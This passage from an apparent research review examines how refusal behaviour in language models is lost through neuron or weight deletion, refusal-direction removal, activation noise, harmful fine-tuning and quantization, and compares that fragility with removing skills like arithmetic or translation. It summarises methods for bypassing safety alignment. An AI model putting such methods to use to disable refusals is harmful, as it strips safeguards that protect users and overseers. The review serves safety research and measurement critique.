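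The damage was greater when the researchers presented the 472 requests under eight conditions, one without an image and seven with different images. The refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell by 43 points on average, ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. At least eight of the ten models had refused each request as plain text, so the refusal rate had a lot of room to fall.

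These neurons mainly affect refusals of harmful text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to harm shown in an image, they found at most nine per model, and silencing them changed the refusal rate on new requests by no more than 6.3 points. The finding that a small set of neurons controls refusal may therefore not extend to requests where the harm is only in the image.

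### Altering the activity of one neuron

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that altering one neuron's activity can suppress refusals in seven models, according to two judges that don't rely on refusal phrases. The intervention sets the neuron's value and deletes nothing, so it isn't directly comparable to removing a super weight. The difference matters because an imposed value can pass a false signal to the rest of the model, as may have happened with the attention heads that Zhou and colleagues altered.

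In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) used three increasingly strict tests to examine how much harmful content interventions of this kind produce. A response passed the loosest test if it didn't open with a refusal. To pass the second, the whole response had to be coherent and free of refusal. To pass the strictest, it had to contain specific content that would help someone carry out the request.

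The tests gave sharply different results. In one of six cases in Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 62% of 24 requests coherently and without refusing, but none of its answers contained anything usable. In three other cases, 75% to 88% of the answers contained usable content, so safety was actually lost in half of the Llama cases. In the Qwen models, the apparent successes were mostly new opening words, or text on a dangerous subject with nothing usable in it. This agrees with the count of 520 responses from Qwen3-4B, but Liu also led that study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Where usable content appeared, it came well after the opening, which is another reason to distrust tests that stop after a few words.

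### Why the studies disagree

*Perturbation Probing* reports almost no harmful compliance, while the vision-language study reports substantial losses of refusal. The results conflict much less when the responses are sorted in the same way. If a warning counts as a refusal, as it did for GPT-4o, the deletion in Qwen3-4B removed between 3 and 99 refusals out of 520, or 1% to 19%. Refusal rates in the vision-language models fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on familiar requests and 2 to 21 on new ones, so the ranges overlap.

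The conflicting results on Qwen3-4B itself are harder to explain. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko deleted neurons from a model of that name, its responses had average harmfulness scores of 0.79 or 0.89, depending on the search method. Their judge gave no credit for useless answers, so a warning alone should have scored close to zero. Taking the worst of five rounds inflates the 0.79, but could hardly have raised it from near zero. More likely, they deleted different neurons. If so, deletion can remove the tendency to warn, even though that tendency survived when researchers deleted one set of 50 neurons chosen for their effect on the model's first word.

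The ratios also varied by model, from 0.09 to 1.88 across the ten vision-language models under the same search and judge, so no single model can settle whether deletion removes refusals or only their wording. The effect of a small deletion also doesn't predict the effect of a large one. Wei and colleagues removed 3% of Llama 2's weights, a share about 200 times larger than 50 neurons out of 350,208. They scored responses with a phrase list, so the true loss of safety in their experiment could be smaller than the success rates suggest.

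Changed wording can't explain every result. Silencing 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B lowered its refusal rate on direct harmful requests from 93% to 6%, as scored by a judge that counted warnings as refusals. The model's MMLU accuracy was 50.8% before and 51.1% after.

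## Can a single skill be cut out as cleanly as safety?

Wei and colleagues stopped refusals in a model with 7 billion weights by deleting up to 3% of them, or 210 million. Apple's researchers destroyed a model of the same size by deleting one weight. By this count, general ability is up to 210 million times as fragile as refusal. Yet people usually conclude from the 3% result that refusal is more fragile, because the model could still answer ordinary questions afterward. Both conclusions rest on comparing a deletion that broke the whole model with one chosen to remove only refusal.

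### One weight against 210 million

The counts of one weight for ability and 210 million for refusal come from searches with different rules. The search for super weights put no limit on the damage, while Wei and colleagues excluded the weights most important to the whole model. If both searches had tried to stop the behavior regardless of other damage, one weight would probably have been enough in each case, because Llama-2-7B-chat has a super weight and a model that writes only stray characters can't decline a request. Nobody seems to have counted refusals after that deletion, however. If both searches had been required to spare general ability, the rule would work for refusal but make no sense for general ability, which would have to be removed and preserved at once.

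The 210 million weights aren't a minimum either. The method starts from the same share of top-scoring weights in every row of every matrix, including rows that may contribute nothing to refusals. Altering a single attention head, with about 400,000 weights, also stopped many refusals in the same model.

### Shared and separable weights

Deleting weights that serve many behaviors damages all of those behaviors. A behavior is separable if it also depends on weights that the others don't need. Refusal depends on both kinds. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand that the user wants instructions, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then write a suitable reply. Damage to reading or writing therefore damages refusal too, but a model that has lost only the ability to decide to refuse can still read and write. This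 is why deleting the top safety weights without the subtraction reduced the model to guessing.

Models that process images show the same overlap. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) reports that neurons that contribute strongly to safety in these models also tend to contribute strongly to ordinary tasks. General ability also seems to be concentrated in the strongest components of a model's matrices. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a model rebuilt from only the top 5% of these components kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four language tests. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tests have only two or three possible answers and a model that guessed would still keep much of its score.

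Not every loss of ability harms refusal. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off the attention heads most important for reasoning, and performance fell on reasoning tasks but held steady on safety tasks. They conclude that refusals don't depend on deep reasoning. But they also note that the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, so it may have been less sensitive to the damage. The result still suggests that refusal depends mainly on basic reading and writing, and that reasoning may be separable from it.

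### How gibberish counts as unsafe

A scoring method that only searches for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, while a judge that requires harmful content counts it as safe. If a model writes only punctuation after losing its super weight, its attack success rate would be 100% by the first method and 0% by the second. Safety would look either completely fragile or unbreakable, although the model can neither help nor refuse.

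The six ability tests in the Llama 2 experiment have a matching weakness, because a model can rank ready-made answers without being able to write. A deletion that damaged writing more than ranking would therefore raise the measured attack success rate and leave measured ability fairly high, the same pattern as removing safety and leaving ability intact. Damaged writing could explain part of the success rates in the runs where accuracy fell to 0.51, but it probably doesn't explain the results of the rank deletions, which didn't lower accuracy, or of the later studies with stricter judges.

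None of the six tests covers arithmetic or programming, so the deletion could have removed either skill without changing the average much. Tests of those skills have the opposite scoring error, because a model that writes gibberish solves no problems and is scored as having lost the skill. An experiment on a single skill therefore needs control tasks that also require writing.

### The fair test

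A fair test applies the same subtraction to one narrow skill, such as arithmetic, and compares the result with a random deletion of the same size. One way to combine the results is

selectivity = (extra loss in the target skill) − (average extra loss in the others)

where "extra" means beyond the loss from the random deletion. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of this type for attention heads. It subtracts the effect of removing equally many random heads, then checks whether a skill's heads matter more for tasks that require the skill than for tasks that don't.

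### Arithmetic

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, ran an early version of this test that is still one of the closest matches to the safety experiments. They scored each weight by its size times the size of its inputs:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here X_j stands for all the values that the weight W_ij multiplies while the model processes a set of examples. They scored each weight once on grade-school math problems and once on questions about reading comprehension or general knowledge, then kept the weights that ranked high only for math. Karamat and Chamon later applied the same score and subtraction to safety.

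The experiment covered five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, four of them trained to follow instructions. Christ and colleagues used 500 examples of each kind and repeated the search five times with different samples. Without the subtraction, deleting the top math weights destroyed the other skills too, much as in the safety experiment. With the subtraction, the models lost their ability to solve the math problems, while their scores in reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as after deleting the same number of random weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the deleted weights made up 1.51% or 1.84% of the model, depending on the comparison questions, a share similar to that for refusals in Llama 2.

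Christ and colleagues checked that the damaged model could still write. In their sample outputs, its solution to a math problem was incoherent, but its replies to reading and knowledge questions made sense. They also tested eight tasks not used in the search. Scores fell on all three math tasks, including a multiple-choice one that required no written solution. Scores mostly held on the other five, although one of these is uninformative because the models could only guess at the answers, whatever was deleted.

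Two searches for the math weights, using different samples of at least 100 examples each, also agreed on roughly 95% of the weights. When other researchers ran ten searches for safety weights with the same kind of score, only 25% to 37% of the weights found by at least one search were found by all ten. This gives a reason to doubt that safety has an unusually compact and definite location. It doesn't prove that math weights are better defined, because two searches on similar problems agree more easily than ten searches on ten sets of examples.

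Word problems can exaggerate the loss, however, because one mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a deletion lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 80%, the chance of getting all ten steps of a problem right would fall from 90% to 11%. A model could then fail most problems while keeping much of its arithmetic. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because scores on the multiple-choice task dropped too.

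Arithmetic also depends on a few attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing five heads can lower performance in mathematics or programming by up to 60% while largely sparing unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads hold about 5 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. To find them, the researchers switched off many random groups of heads, measured the change in the score each time, and estimated each head's contribution by fitting the equation

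y = Φx + ε

Each row of Φ records which heads were turned off in one run, y holds the scores, x holds the effect of each head, and ε is the part of the scores that the sum of these effects doesn't predict.

In tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights, skills tended to be more localized in larger models. Removing certain heads, called "universal heads", damaged many skills at once. In early experiments, a model that kept the heads specific to a task but lost most of the others did badly even on that task. Arithmetic, like refusal, therefore seems to depend mostly on shared parts, with a small part of its own that researchers can remove separately.

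### Programming

The most direct recent test for programming is *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026). In three models, deleting a region of 0.5% of the weights lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to zero, while deleting the same number of other weights of similar size did not. This control is better than the one in the Llama 2 safety experiment, where the random deletion removed over three times as many weights as the targeted one. No model met the researchers' criterion for general collapse, but scores on grade-school math fell in every condition, and the researchers describe the region as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

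A model could score zero on HumanEval and still be able to solve the problems. A program has to run correctly to count, so one consistent fault, such as bad indentation, could make every answer fail. Counting refusal phrases can mislead in a similar way, because a model may stop using them but still withhold help.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a more gradual measure, the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly. They scored each neuron by how active it was on code compared with other text:

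score = average activity on code / (average activity on other text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then deleted the highest-scoring feed-forward neurons in 50 steps and recalculated the scores after each step, because other neurons can take over from those already deleted.

Their separation was far from clean. In OPT-6.7B, a model Meta released in 2022, removing about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed about 20% of the accuracy on general text. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, they could remove only about 35% of the accuracy on code. The separation looks cleaner when measured by perplexity, which rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from ordinary text, so how cleanly a skill can be removed also depends on what the experiment tries to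 spare.

Separability also differed between models. Programming was less separable in Pythia than in OPT and Galactica, which were trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would make skills more redundant and so harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did make refusal harder to remove by switching off neurons during safety training, but they chose neurons that refusal depended on rather than random ones. The three model series also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. Still, how separable a skill is seems to depend partly on training, as it does for refusal.

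Pochinkov and Schoots also used their method to remove toxic behavior from Llama-2-7B. After they deleted 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons, the share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Although few outputs were toxic to begin with, the result shows that selective deletion can remove unwanted behavior as well as safeguards.

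### Languages and translation

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that serve a single language. They recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active on Wikipedia text in each of seven languages, converted these frequencies into shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the share for language k. A neuron that responds only to French has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to all seven languages has the maximum, about 1.95. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were rarely active in any language. In Llama-2-70B, this gave about 5,000 to 6,000 neurons for each language except English, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the total.

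Silencing the neurons for one language raised perplexity mainly in that language. The results for written answers were less clear-cut. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10, and the intact model averaged 2.86 to 4.30, depending on the language. The table, calculated from the published ratings, shows how many more points the average fell after each deletion than after silencing random neurons.

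| Neurons silenced | Loss in that language | Average loss in the other five | Selectivity | Largest loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.50 | 1.22 | Indonesian, 0.86 |
| French | 1.72 | 0.63 | 1.09 | Spanish, 1.06 |
| Indonesian | 1.58 | 0.56 | 1.02 | French, 1.12 |
| Japanese | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.58 | Indonesian, 1.05 |
| Spanish | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.50 | French, 1.65 |
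| Vietnamese | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 | French, 1.03 |

Silencing the Spanish neurons hurt French more than Spanish, and silencing the Vietnamese neurons hurt three other languages more than Vietnamese. Overlap between related languages explains some of this. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese, which partly share a script, have about 25% of their neurons in common. But French and Vietnamese aren't related. The ratings are also noisy. Silencing random neurons raised the Indonesian score by 0.26 points, so small differences in the table aren't reliable. The method doesn't exclude neurons that other tasks need, and excluding them might separate the languages better.

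*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found little overlap between the parts of a model most active in, for example, English and Arabic mathematics. This also suggests some separation between languages, though overlap alone doesn't show what deleting those parts would do.

Two studies of translation appear to disagree. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the attention heads most important for translation also harmed single-language tasks, more than removing random heads from the same layers did. This suggests that translation relies on heads the model needs for language in general. But the researchers ranked the heads by their effect on translation alone and, unlike in the safety deletion, did not spare those that also matter for other tasks.

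*SCALPEL* (2026) instead trained small low-rank changes to remove a skill while preserving performance on ordinary text. Translation accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, while perplexity barely changed (11.12 before, 11.05 after) and the overall capability score rose slightly, from 0.497 to 0.513. The method reduced performance on all but one of 24 tasks, spatial reasoning, although perplexity rose noticeably for some tasks that require a lot of writing. Translation therefore seems at least partly separable when the method protects everything else, but the model kept more than two thirds of its translation accuracy.

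### Is refusal easier to remove than a skill?

Some skills, like refusal, depend on a small share of a model's weights. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko attribute the fragility of safety to its sparse mechanisms, and cite several studies in which deleting 1% to 5% of the neurons weakened safety with little effect on general ability. Arithmetic and programming are about as sparse, since deleting 0.5% to 2% of the weights can largely remove them from a model that otherwise still works. Narrow skills may often have their own small sets of neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in six models. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

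The evidence that refusal is easier to remove is stronger when the experiment removes a direction instead of individual weights. The rank deletion in Llama-2-7B-chat stopped most refusals with no measurable loss of accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed either the refusal direction or, as a matched control, a random direction from six newer models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and tested each version on 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points in five of the models. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, compared with 74.8% after the random removal. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. The test allowed only a few tokens per answer, so it wouldn't have detected damage to writing or to longer calculations.

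Refusal may be simpler to control than other skills because it is largely one decision, which a model usually expresses in its first few words, whereas translating or solving a word problem takes many different operations. If so, a single direction could control most refusals even though no single direction controls arithmetic. That would make refusal easier to switch off, but it wouldn't mean that refusal depends on fewer weights.

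At the level of individual weights, the evidence doesn't show that refusal is more separable than arithmetic or programming. The arithmetic result is arguably cleaner, because other skills lost no more than they did under a random deletion of the same size. In the safety study, the Llama 2 models lost noticeable accuracy, and there was no such control. Individual languages look harder to separate than refusal, at least with the methods researchers have used. These comparisons are all between different models, and both the arithmetic and safety studies chose the search settings that worked best on the tests.

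None of these studies removed refusal, arithmetic, programming and a language from the same model, with the same score, the same number of deleted weights and equally thorough searches. Christ and colleagues didn't count refusals after deleting the math weights from four instruction-tuned models. Wei and colleagues didn't test arithmetic or programming after deleting the safety weights, so their 3% could include weights that those skills need. Llama-3.1-8B would be a practical model for this experiment, since researchers have already located math-specific weights and attention heads in it and measured how deleting neurons weakens its tendency to refuse.

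## Do random noise and compression cost safety before ability?

In most of the deletions described so far, researchers searched for the weights behind a particular behavior and removed them. Random noise and compression don't target any behavior, so if safety is simply more fragile than ability, they should damage safety first.

Random noise and compression often don't damage safety before ability. Small random changes to the weights leave refusals of plain harmful requests almost unchanged. Compression has removed refusals from some models that still wrote well, but it has left other models' refusals intact and made at least one model refuse more.

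### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved a model's weights in a random direction and measured how often attacks succeeded at each distance α:

f(α) = S(θ + α · d̂)

Here θ stands for the trained weights, d̂ for the direction and S for the attack success rate. They drew one random number per weight from a bell curve, then rescaled the result in each layer i:

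d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

The term ‖θ_i‖ is the length of the layer's weights, treated as one long vector. The rescaling makes α a proportion, so at α = 0.1 every layer moves by a tenth of its own length. The same α therefore disturbs layers with large or small weights to a comparable degree.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B on 80 harmful requests, moving the weights by up to half their length in either direction. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed about the same within a region around the trained weights, then rose sharply over a short distance. They call the flat region a "safety basin" and compare its edge to a step. They measured the rate at 20 points along each direction, about one every 5% of the weights' length, so the edge could be somewhat less sudden than it looks.

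The basin also appeared when Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, scored the responses instead of the phrase list, and when the requests came from a different collection. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight one.

The flat region surprised the researchers. A little fine-tuning can remove refusals, which had suggested that a small step in any direction might do the same. In their test, training Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2%, but training it on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together left the rate close to zero. Their plots show the model leaving the basin when trained only on harmful examples and staying inside when trained on the mixture.

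The basin also depends on the system prompt. Peng and colleagues score each basin by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate over the distances at which at least some attacks fail, so the score measures the basin's depth rather than its width. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with its usual system prompt and 20.8 without one, so much of its apparent robustness came from the prompt.

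Noise can even make a model safer. Four of six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had developed against Llama 2 worked on the intact model, but the success rate was much lower after some small changes to the weights. These prompts seem to depend on the exact weights more than ordinary refusals do.

### Ability along the same direction

Peng and colleagues compared safety with ability by moving Llama-2-7B-chat's weights along a single random direction and testing the model on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, and the curves differed in shape between subjects, but none had a flat region with a sudden edge. The researchers conclude that such a basin is unique to safety. Their abstract describes ability as highest at the trained weights and declining gradually with more noise.

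The appendix doesn't fully support that description. The algebra score also peaked at α = 0.2, and the model did slightly better on foreign policy at 0.15 than at its trained weights. These gains may be luck, since the algebra test has only 100 questions with four options each. One model, one direction and three multiple-choice subjects are also too few to show how noise affects ability in general. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, because a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, while an exam score averages many questions.

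The paper's sample responses give a better idea of what fails first. The table describes how Llama-2-7B-chat answered a simple budget problem and a request for a guide to spreading computer viruses.

| Distance moved (α) | Budget problem | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Began to comply |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refused |
| 0.25 | Called the problem unclear | Refused |
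| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

Moving the weights a quarter of the way out in one random direction made the model stop refusing, but it could still do the arithmetic. Moving them the same distance in the opposite direction had the reverse effect: the model still refused but had trouble with the arithmetic. These are single responses, so they can't show how common either pattern is, but they do show that random noise doesn't always break safety first.

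The model still wrote fluently at distances where attacks usually succeeded. Its perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until α passed about 0.4. But fluency is a low standard for general ability, as the response to the budget problem at 0.25 shows.

### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, left the weights alone and added random noise to the activations entering every layer:

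A′ = A + ε

The researchers drew new noise ε for every forward pass, so the disturbance changes from one token to the next, whereas a change to the weights stays the same for the whole conversation. They ran each noise level 12 times and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses to harmful requests.

| Chat model | Unsafe responses without noise | Highest average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5% | 31% |
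| Gemma-7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2-7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 30% | 35% |

Noise made every model in the table less safe, though Yi only slightly. Even at the worst noise levels, about two thirds or more of the responses were still safe. The researchers chose each model's noise levels by looking for a range in which safety changed significantly and the text stayed coherent. So the table shows that such a range exists, but it doesn't show that safety fails at the lowest level of noise that has any effect.

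Shahani and Scheutz found no such range for Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text, so it lost the ability to write before noise produced any harmful answers. They suspect that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmlessness made its refusals more resistant to noise. They didn't test this, and Qwen2.5 also differs from Qwen2 in other ways, such as having more than twice as much pretraining data.

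Shahani and Scheutz tested safety in chat models but measured general ability in other models made from the same or closely related base models. They say that reasoning "remains largely intact" under noise, which would make safety more fragile than reasoning. But several versions of Gemma-2B that they had trained on grade-school math lost accuracy over the same range of noise that made the chat version less safe. The versions with more training started out more accurate but ended up at about the same level as the rest.

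The other test used a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from Llama-3.1-8B. Without noise, it solved 4 of 15 problems from a difficult high-school mathematics competition. It did about as well at the three lowest noise levels, averaging 3.2 to 4.2 problems. At the next level, its average fell to 1.8. The same amount of noise raised the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests only from 1% to 1.8%. At the noise level where the chat model's rate reached 22%, the reasoning model averaged 1.4 problems.

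By this comparison, mathematical ability declined before safety did. Shahani and Scheutz reached the opposite conclusion by examining the solutions, most of which still had a sensible structure and contained isolated arithmetic mistakes. The two readings are compatible because a single mistake can ruin a long solution. The comparison is rough because it involves two different fine-tuned models and only 15 problems. Shahani and Scheutz couldn't have measured the loss of safety in the reasoning model itself because it already answered 71% of the harmful requests without noise.

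### Why firm refusals survive rounding

Quantization is the most common disturbance to weights in practice. At 4 bits, it limits each weight to 16 possible values, usually scaled separately for each small group of weights.

*QuantiBias* (2026) offers an explanation of which behaviors rounding should affect. It treats a response as a decision with a margin m, which is how strongly the model favors that decision over the alternative. Rounding shifts the margin by a random amount with a typical size of σ. The chance that the decision flips is then

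P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Every bit removed doubles σ, because it doubles the spacing between the available values.

Suppose σ is 1 at 4 bits. A firm refusal with a margin of 4 has a 0.003% chance of flipping at 4 bits, 2.3% at 3 bits and 16% at 2 bits. A hesitant refusal with a margin of 0.5 has a 31% chance of flipping at 4 bits. The same amount of rounding can therefore disrupt one behavior and leave another intact, even if the weights behind both are equally exposed.

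*QuantiBias* found that as precision fell, the models it tested kept refusing openly harmful requests, but their open-ended answers became more biased. It attributes the difference to alignment training, which directly reinforces refusals of obvious harm, so models refuse these requests by a wide margin. The explanation also fits the safety basin, which Peng and colleagues measured mostly with blatant requests. If the explanation is right, blatant requests are a poor test of whether compression has weakened safety, because less certain refusals should fail first.

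### Refusals and text quality in compressed models

According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues reported in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. Rounding to 4 bits sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Xu and colleagues argued in *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of compressed models, according to Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026).

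Kadadekar tested whether a compressed model that still writes well can be trusted to refuse as before. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion weights, compressed using GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, with versions from 8 bits down to 2. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

Kadadekar measured text quality with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare an answer with a reference answer. The table lists the ten cases in which quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by more than 10 percentage points.

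| Model | Compression | Change in refusal rate | Change in text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | −13.6 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |
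| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | −12.3 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2-bit GGUF | −11.4 | −2.1 |

Safety failed before ability in 7 of the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. These are among the clearest cases of this happening under a change that wasn't aimed at safety. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, both methods ruined text quality and refusals together. The most common 4-bit GGUF version did far less harm. It changed the refusal rate, as scored by a judge model, by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models.

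The table probably overstates some of the losses, because its figures seem to come from a search for refusal phrases. Under the judge model's labels, the GPTQ versions changed by at most 51.4 points, but the table's largest GPTQ loss is 68.2. The 3-bit versions changed by at most 8.2 points, which would put the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B below Kadadekar's threshold of 10. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category when a second judge model relabeled the responses, but doesn't explain how this fits with the smaller figures.

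BERTScore is also a weak measure of ability. It gives high scores to answers that resemble a reference answer, and a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose by more than 8 points after compression to 4 bits, though compression is unlikely to have made the model more capable. Kadadekar reserved two tests of knowledge and reasoning as separate checks on ability but based the comparison on text quality. The results therefore show that models can lose refusals while their text still looks good, but not how much accuracy they lost.

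As compression increased, refusals tended to move in the same direction as quality, measured by BERTScore, in three of the six models and in the opposite direction in the other three.

### When 4-bit rounding makes a model refuse more

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used stricter scoring on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights: a judge model checked whether the content of each response did what the request asked. One test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued it. The other used jailbreak prompts and had the model write the whole reply.

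Kaya measured ability by how well each compressed model predicted the original model's answers to 200 harmless prompts. The table shows these results as increases in perplexity, calculated from the published likelihoods. A positive number in the last column means more compliance.

| Model and test | Compression | Increase in perplexity | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | 8-bit | 0% | +0.7 |
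| | 4-bit, standard | 15% | +6.2 |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 8% | +4.8 |
| | 4-bit, MXFP4 | 30% | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | 8-bit | 0% | −1.3 |
| | 4-bit, standard | 4% | −10.3 |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 3% | +1.0 |
| | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4% | −5.2 |
| | 4-bit, MXFP4 | 7% | −16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reply already begun | 4-bit, standard | 15% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, jailbreak prompts | 4-bit, standard | 15% | +3.8 |

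MXFP4, another 4-bit number format, raised perplexity the most in every model but had no clear effect on how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply. Standard 4-bit rounding raised that model's perplexity half as much and made it less safe. Qwen3-4B lost about as much ability by this measure as Qwen2.5-3B did, with no statistically reliable change in safety on either test. In these cases ability declined measurably with no clear change in safety, the reverse of the pattern in Kadadekar's table.

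Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after standard 4-bit rounding, but the compressed model was no better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while barely changing on plainly worded safe requests. This rise is less certain than the drop in compliance because Kaya didn't plan that comparison in advance or correct it for multiple testing.

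The estimated safety loss in Qwen2.5-3B depends on who scores the responses. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of responses by hand, without knowing which model wrote which, and estimated that harmful responses increased by 19.4 points (uncertainty range 6 to 33) instead of 6.2. Much of the disagreement involved replies that the length limit cut off just as they began to comply.

Rounding also changes many individual responses while barely changing the overall compliance rate. At 8 bits, perplexity stayed almost the same, but the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the requests in the test with a prepared opening. Changes toward and away from compliance nearly canceled out. Counting only the refusals that disappeared would therefore make almost any disturbance look like a loss of safety.

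Kaya also replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. By a rough calculation for weights that follow a bell curve, 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 moves a layer by about 9% of its length, which is small on the scale that Peng and colleagues used. The random errors raised perplexity about as much as real rounding did, or more. On average, they changed compliance by only 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. Across individual random versions of Llama, the change ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so one sample of noise isn't enough to tell whether a model is fragile.

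This agrees with the safety basin and shows a limit of the margin-based explanation. *QuantiBias* assumes that rounding errors shift decisions about equally in both directions. The real errors in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B shifted many decisions in the same direction, so the pattern of the error matters as well as its size. When Kaya applied half the real error to Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose by just 0.5%, but compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so a change in reasoning or knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

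The studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered its refusal rate by 22.7 points, while Kaya found almost no change with the same method. Kadadekar used plain requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, but the software and scoring also differed. Kaya points out that every compressed copy has its own rounding error, so two copies of one model can behave differently even at the same number of bits.

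Averages over many models can hide such shifts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused safe requests. The overall rate was 18.6% before compression and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, no model changed by more than 3.6 points.

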